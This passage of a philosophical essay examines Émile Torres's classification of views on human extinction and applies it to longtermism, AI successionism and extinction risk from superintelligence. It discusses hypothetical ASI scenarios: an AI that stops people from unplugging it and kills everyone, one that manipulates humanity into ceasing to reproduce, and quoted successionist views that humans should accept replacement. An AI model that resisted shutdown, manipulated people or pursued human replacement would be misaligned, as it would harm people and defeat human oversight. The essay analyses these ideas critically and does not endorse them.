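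Benatar has a firmer, principled basis for opposing killing. He distinguishes between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing. Someone who never exists has no interest in living, but people who exist usually have one, and killing them against their will wrongs them. This prohibition comes from his view of killing, not from his comparison between an empty world and a populated one. Optimists also need a separate prohibition on killing. Without one, a believer in the Total View who expects a wonderful future would have to approve of killing innocent people whenever that made the future sufficiently more secure.

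With this restraint, pro-extinctionism has few practical consequences. In the Truthdig essay, Torres puts the chance that most people will voluntarily stop having children at about zero. *Against Human Extinction* (Current Affairs, 2018) adds that one person's decision not to have children has a negligible effect on humanity's future. A pro-extinctionist who forbids killing will therefore oppose nearly every kind of extinction that is at all likely.

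### Torres's own position

What Torres published in 2023 is not pro-extinctionist, although the Observer presented Torres that way in July of that year. Mantella classifies Torres's book under the equivalence view. He also reports that Torres would find it a pity if humanity died out before science had a complete picture of reality, but regards this as a non-moral preference.

In the 2023 Truthdig essay, Torres calls omnicide "an unspeakable evil" and keeps some distance from the pessimists with phrases such as "or so they'd argue". At the end of the essay, Torres imagines the universe without us and feels its emptiness as a great tragedy, then thinks of the suffering ahead and feels horror.

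Torres's clearest statement is in the 2025 article on superintelligence, where Torres claims to be an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications". A footnote explains that Torres is not a pro-extinctionist but is somewhat sympathetic to the philosophical, empirical and environmental arguments for pro-extinctionism. Torres also has sympathy for some further-loss views, including "humanism", which the footnote does not explain, but thinks equivalence views "seem to be the most correct".

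In *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, another Truthdig article from 2025, Torres writes that our species should "survive and flourish" and urges readers to oppose pro-extinctionism "in all its forms". In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) uses "pro-extinctionism" as an accusation against people in Silicon Valley who want posthumans to take our place.

The three positions can't all be held as final conclusions, since Being Extinct can't be irrelevant, better and worse all at once. But one can sympathize with an argument without accepting its conclusion, and someone who is unsure can reasonably lean towards one view while taking the others seriously. Torres could not, however, reconcile the positions by holding that the gains and losses of Being Extinct are real but cancel out. Being Extinct would then matter after all, and a change in the forecast would make it better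 or worse overall.

The claim that humanity should survive is harder to explain, because equivalence theorists do not object to voluntary extinction. Torres may mean that every likely way of dying out would be horrific, or may be expressing another non-moral preference. If Torres means neither, the claim belongs to a further-loss view.

Torres's pessimism creates the most serious tension. Torres thinks that suffering counts for more than happiness, is inclined to think the world is very bad, and expects a future full of misery. Torres also holds a person-affecting view, as Mantella notes, and on such views it is hard to explain how the happiness of future people could offset their misery. Together these beliefs support the conclusion that an empty world would be better. Torres can resist that conclusion by holding that sparing people misery by never creating them is no improvement. But then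 the absence of future suffering should offer no comfort either, and Torres finds it understandable to take comfort in it.

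## What follows for longtermism and for the risk from AI?

Torres applies the three positions to a single threat in an article on superintelligence. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans in every domain. In the scenario Torres describes, a human-level AI improves itself until it processes information millions of times faster than we do. To the AI, someone reaching down to unplug it would seem to take centuries, so it has plenty of time to stop them. It then kills everyone within a week, by means we cannot understand, and uses the atoms in our bodies for its own ends.

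Torres also imagines an ASI that talks everyone out of having children, and one that kills everyone in an instant. The table compares the verdicts.

| What the ASI does | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinctionist view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades people to stop having children | Not bad, if they choose freely | Very bad | Very good, or at least an improvement |
| Attacks with drones and engineered germs | Extremely bad | Extremely bad, and the lost future may be the worst part | Very bad while people are dying, but better afterwards |
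| Kills everyone instantly and painlessly | Very bad if death harms those who die, otherwise not bad | Very bad in either case | Better afterwards, but most would still oppose the killing |

In the first scenario, the ASI convinces everyone that Benatar is right about the harm of being born, and humanity dies out over about 120 years. Torres thinks equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection if the arguments were good and nobody was under pressure. That condition is demanding, because a machine that can persuade eight billion people of anything could use bad arguments, and people who give in to manipulation may not have chosen freely. An equivalence theorist therefore needs to know how the ASI changed people's minds, while a further-loss theorist can regret the outcome either way.

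The verdict on the third scenario depends on whether death harms the person who dies. After an ordinary murder, a follower of Epicurus can still point to the victim's fear and the family's grief as harms. In this scenario nobody sees death coming and nobody is left to grieve, so an equivalence theorist who agrees with Epicurus has to conclude that nothing bad has happened to the eight billion people who died.

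All these verdicts are conditional on the scenario occurring. In the article, Torres does not endorse that scenario and is "quite skeptical" of people who predict doom from AI. In a footnote, Torres calls *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, mostly science fiction, and points out that adding details makes a story more believable but less probable.

Torres has since moved closer to the people the article doubts. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and agrees with them that an ASI beyond our control would probably kill everyone, but doesn't think ASI is anywhere close. The second judgement now looks less secure. Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that many people in San Francisco expect self-improving AI systems within months.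 By November, in *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) was calling the situation urgent and warning that even an ASI that did what its builders wanted would probably end our species.

### How future people change priorities

Suppose a project would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation (8 billion times one in a million). If Sagan's 500 trillion future people also count, it would save another 500 million.

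Longtermists often use much larger numbers. Torres cites their estimates of 10^45 people per century in the Milky Way and at least 10^58 in the universe. Most of these people would be digital, living in simulations on planet-sized computers powered by stars. Even someone who gave the larger estimate only one chance in a billion billion billion would still expect 10^31 future people, which is 20 million billion times Sagan's figure. Digital people therefore dominate the calculation even for someone with ordinary doubts about them. One can take this as a reason to care about them, or as a reason to distrust a method in which such a remote possibility outweighs everything we know about.

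Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage wrote in 2013 that the worst thing about extinction would be the absence of future generations, which would be far worse than billions of painful deaths. Torres notes that Singer seems to have moved away from longtermism since then.

In his doctoral thesis, from the same year, Beckstead more controversially found it plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He reasoned that rich countries have more innovation and more productive workers, so saving lives there may do more for the far future. Critics often quote only the conclusion. Beckstead also wrote that the two are about equally important by ordinary humanitarian standards, and his claim is about the side effects of saving people, not their worth. It also sets aside cost, and saving a life is usually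 much cheaper in a poor country. Even so, his claim shows that considering the far future can change how we compare people who are alive and in need today.

An equivalence theorist can ignore these future people and still rank extinction by AI among the worst risks. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the risk by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, counting only people already alive.

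The difference appears when money or time is short. Suppose one project lowers the chance that an AI kills everyone by one in a million, and another lowers the chance that a war kills 4 billion people by three in a million. The first saves 8,000 present lives in expectation and the second 12,000, so an equivalence theorist would choose the second. A longtermist who expected humanity to recover from the war would choose the first.

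But concern for existing people doesn't always favour caution. In 2003, Bostrom argued that if we count all future people, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth delaying space colonization by over ten million years. In a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence, he considers the interests of existing people instead and finds that even a high risk of catastrophe may be worth taking. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone alive will otherwise die eventually and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing.

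Suppose people would live another 40 years on average without ASI and another 400 with a friendly one. Someone who wanted to maximize expected years of life should accept up to a 90% chance that ASI kills everyone at once. But patients can refuse risky surgery, whereas nobody has asked the eight billion people alive today whether they accept this risk. An equivalence theorist who objects to involuntary death can therefore reject the gamble, though not by appealing to future generations.

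### When replacement isn't extinction

On the simplest definition, human extinction has occurred if humanity once existed and no longer does. An AI that killed us all would then cause human extinction unless the AI itself counted as humanity.

Bostrom's definition, Earth-originating intelligent life, seems to include any ASI we build. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Their definition is stricter because the ASI must matter morally and count as our descendant. A mindless machine that turned the world into paperclips would not meet it, though it would arguably meet Bostrom's. If the ASI counts as human, then killing all of *Homo sapiens* would, as Torres puts it, be more like genocide than omnicide.

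This sounds worse than it is. Bostrom's concept of existential risk also covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential for a good future, so he would still count a universe of paperclips as an existential catastrophe. The murder of eight billion people would also be horrific whatever we call it.

The ambiguity also affects public appeals. Many senior AI researchers have endorsed a statement that calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" (quoted in *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). People can sign it whichever definition of extinction they have in mind.

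### The charge of pro-extinctionism

Torres thinks many people in Silicon Valley do want successors, and calls this view pro-extinctionism. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres coined the label TESCREAL for seven related ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. According to *The Media Is Failing Us*, they share the hope that we will create or become posthumans who colonize the universe. Torres, who once belonged to this movement, also claims that every major company trying to build ASI emerged from it.

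Torres extends the charge to people who try to make AI safe. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) argues that an existential catastrophe means any failure to reach a posthuman utopia, and that an "aligned" ASI is one that avoids this. On this account, the traditional aim of AI safety is to bring about a future in which Torres believes our species would die out. But Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe refers more generally to lost potential, and many people who have no opinion about posthumans want to prevent AI from killing them.

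Advocates of a posthuman future disagree about who should replace us. AI successionists want to build AIs that are separate from us and let them take over. The statistician Olle Häggström and the journalist Sigal Samuel both wrote about them in 2026. Torres quotes Samuel's Vox article, which defines successionists as people who consider AI "our rightful heir" and think it wrong to keep the machines down, even if we go extinct. Others want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres complains that journalists who write only about successionism overlook this second group.

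Some people are successionists. Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, describes Michael Druggan, who worked at Elon Musk's company xAI until Musk fired him. Druggan wanted to build a "worthy successor", and thought that if it harvested the atoms in our bodies to build data centres, we should "accept that fate".

Uploading might kill people too. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, points out that a computer could run two copies of an uploaded mind, one in France and one in China. Torres concludes that the upload would not be you, since nobody can be in two places at once. If Torres is right, everyone would die if everyone uploaded. Parfit, discussing similar cases of duplication, agreed that neither copy would be the original person, but thought this hardly mattered, because the memories, character and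 plans that people care about would continue.

Torres also distinguishes the replacement view, that posthumans should take our place, from the coexistence view, that they should live alongside us. Torres considers coexistence implausible because we would be useless to posthumans and would use resources they wanted. That may be right, but people keep plenty of animals and old buildings they have no practical use for. Whether posthumans would keep us depends on their values, which alignment research, as usually understood, aims to influence.

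People who hope for coexistence are not in favour of extinction, even if coexistence would fail. Predicting an outcome is different from wanting it. Torres, for example, predicts that ASI would destroy us but doesn't want it to. Someone building AI at a large lab told Teslo that he expected humanity to lose power permanently to an AI he hoped would be benevolent, but that he would prefer a different outcome. Torres could fairly call people reckless for pursuing a project they expect to end our species. But people who expect coexistence would be reckless only if they ought to know better.

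The meaning of "pro-extinctionist" has also changed. In Torres's classification, it refers to people such as Benatar, who prefer an empty world to a populated one. Someone who welcomes posthumans but would hate an empty universe doesn't object to terminal extinction but dreads final extinction. She ranks a world of happy posthumans above a human one and an empty world last, while Benatar would put the empty world first. They would disagree about almost every way humanity could end other than replacement by posthumans, and she would have as much reason as anyone to prevent a pandemic.

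Torres has a basis for the wider use. According to a footnote in the article on superintelligence, some further-loss views count as pro-extinctionist if "humanity" means only *Homo sapiens*. On that definition, the term fits people who think our species should be replaced, but not people who merely wouldn't mind if it were, or who hope for coexistence. Using one word for all these people and for Benatar hides the kind of disagreement that Torres's vocabulary was meant to reveal.

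The classification is of little help in judging a milder prospect, in which humans survive but AI runs the world. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, discusses *AI 2040*, which describes people willingly handing power to trustworthy AIs. Humanity has not gone extinct in that future, so a person who holds any of the three positions could welcome it or oppose it.

### What the accused have said

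Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that we could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. A bootloader is the program that starts a computer's operating system. Altman thought a merger was probably the best case, and he has signed up with Nectome, a startup that offers to preserve people's brains for uploading. This plan to avoid being left behind may well mean the end of *Homo sapiens* as we know it, but it doesn't show that he wants other beings to take our place.

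In October 2026 Musk used the same metaphor, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Many readers thought he was endorsing our replacement. In the post he is at least cheerful about a future in which humans have done their part, but he doesn't say what should happen to them afterwards.

The evidence against Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is weaker. Torres writes that Amodei "promises" that people may be able to become wholly digital within three to eight years. In the passage Torres quotes elsewhere, Amodei says only that uploads "might someday" help humanity transcend its physical limitations. Torres adds that Amodei mentions risks, and concedes that he would probably never say in public that our species should die out.

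Torres has a better case against Yudkowsky. Truthdig quotes Yudkowsky as saying he isn't worried about a better organism replacing us, but "that the organism won't be better". He said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create godlike beings who cared about each other and enjoyed themselves, though he insisted we do not face this choice. He also wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once people could have transhuman ones. On the narrow definition of humanity, these remarks favour replacement, at least under certain conditions.

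Yet Yudkowsky also saw a case for letting existing people stay as they are, with eternal youth and no brain upgrades. His remark about clearing "all the humans off the Earth" and leaving it as a park is ambiguous. He had just described a happy future as beings of light living in a vast computer, so he may have meant that people would move there. Either way, he fears extinction. *The Problem*, which he co-wrote, argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, leaving neither humans nor worthy successors.

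### How longtermists reply

Torres writes that even moderate longtermism builds on the Total View, but Greaves and MacAskill argue that their case for longtermism does not depend on it. Someone who sees no value in adding happy people can still care how well life goes for those who will exist anyway. If a powerful AI or a world government might lock in bad values for millions of years, preventing that could be extremely important even if the number of future people stayed the same.

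This is a good reply to the claim that longtermists must want as many people as possible. It is less helpful for the case against extinction, because an empty future has nobody whose life could go better. Longtermists need some further-loss view to count that emptiness as a loss, but it need not be the Total View. Ord's argument from cosmic significance is one alternative.

Critics also worry that such enormous stakes could justify terrible acts. Prominent longtermists deny this. MacAskill holds that it is wrong to do harm even to bring about the best outcome, and Ord warns against thinking that high stakes permit people to do whatever it takes. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* objects that Torres's main argument for the danger of these movements relies on their fondness for "wild thought experiments" and what these might imply. What someone concludes about an imaginary case is weak evidence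 of what they would do in a real one. But longtermists who rule out serious harm can still choose whom to help, and the far future can affect that choice, as Beckstead's claim illustrates.

Dangerous proposals also don't always depend on counting future people. According to Truthdig, Yudkowsky and Soares would support military action to stop ASI even if it risked a nuclear war. Yudkowsky puts the chance that ASI will kill us all above 95%, which means more than 7.6 billion expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive. A 10% chance of a war that killed 4 billion would mean 400 million expected deaths. If military action would reliably prevent ASI, even someone who counted only the living would find the war worth risking if they accepted these figures. That conclusion depends mostly on the forecast about ASI, so a critic should question the forecast first.

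In *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, Torres fears that utilitarians at AI companies will persuade governments to grant AI systems moral standing, and that human needs will then come second. A person-affecting view, which sets aside people who might never exist, would not prevent this, because conscious AIs, once they exist, are actual beings whose lives can go well or badly. Someone who wants to put humans first would still have to argue that AIs are not conscious or that their interests count for less.

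The clearest practical dispute is over whether anyone should ever build ASI. Torres wants a permanent ban and doubts that people could keep control of a system that constantly rewrites itself. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop for now, but their organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in a 2024 report that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic". The writer Scott Alexander, whom Torres quotes, thinks a permanent ban would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". On an equivalence view, a ban could deprive people of cures and longer lives, but the absence of future digital people would harm nobody. For a longtermist who hopes for 10^58 of them, never building ASI could be nearly as great a loss as extinction. People with either view can support the same moratorium today and still disagree about whether it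 should ever end.
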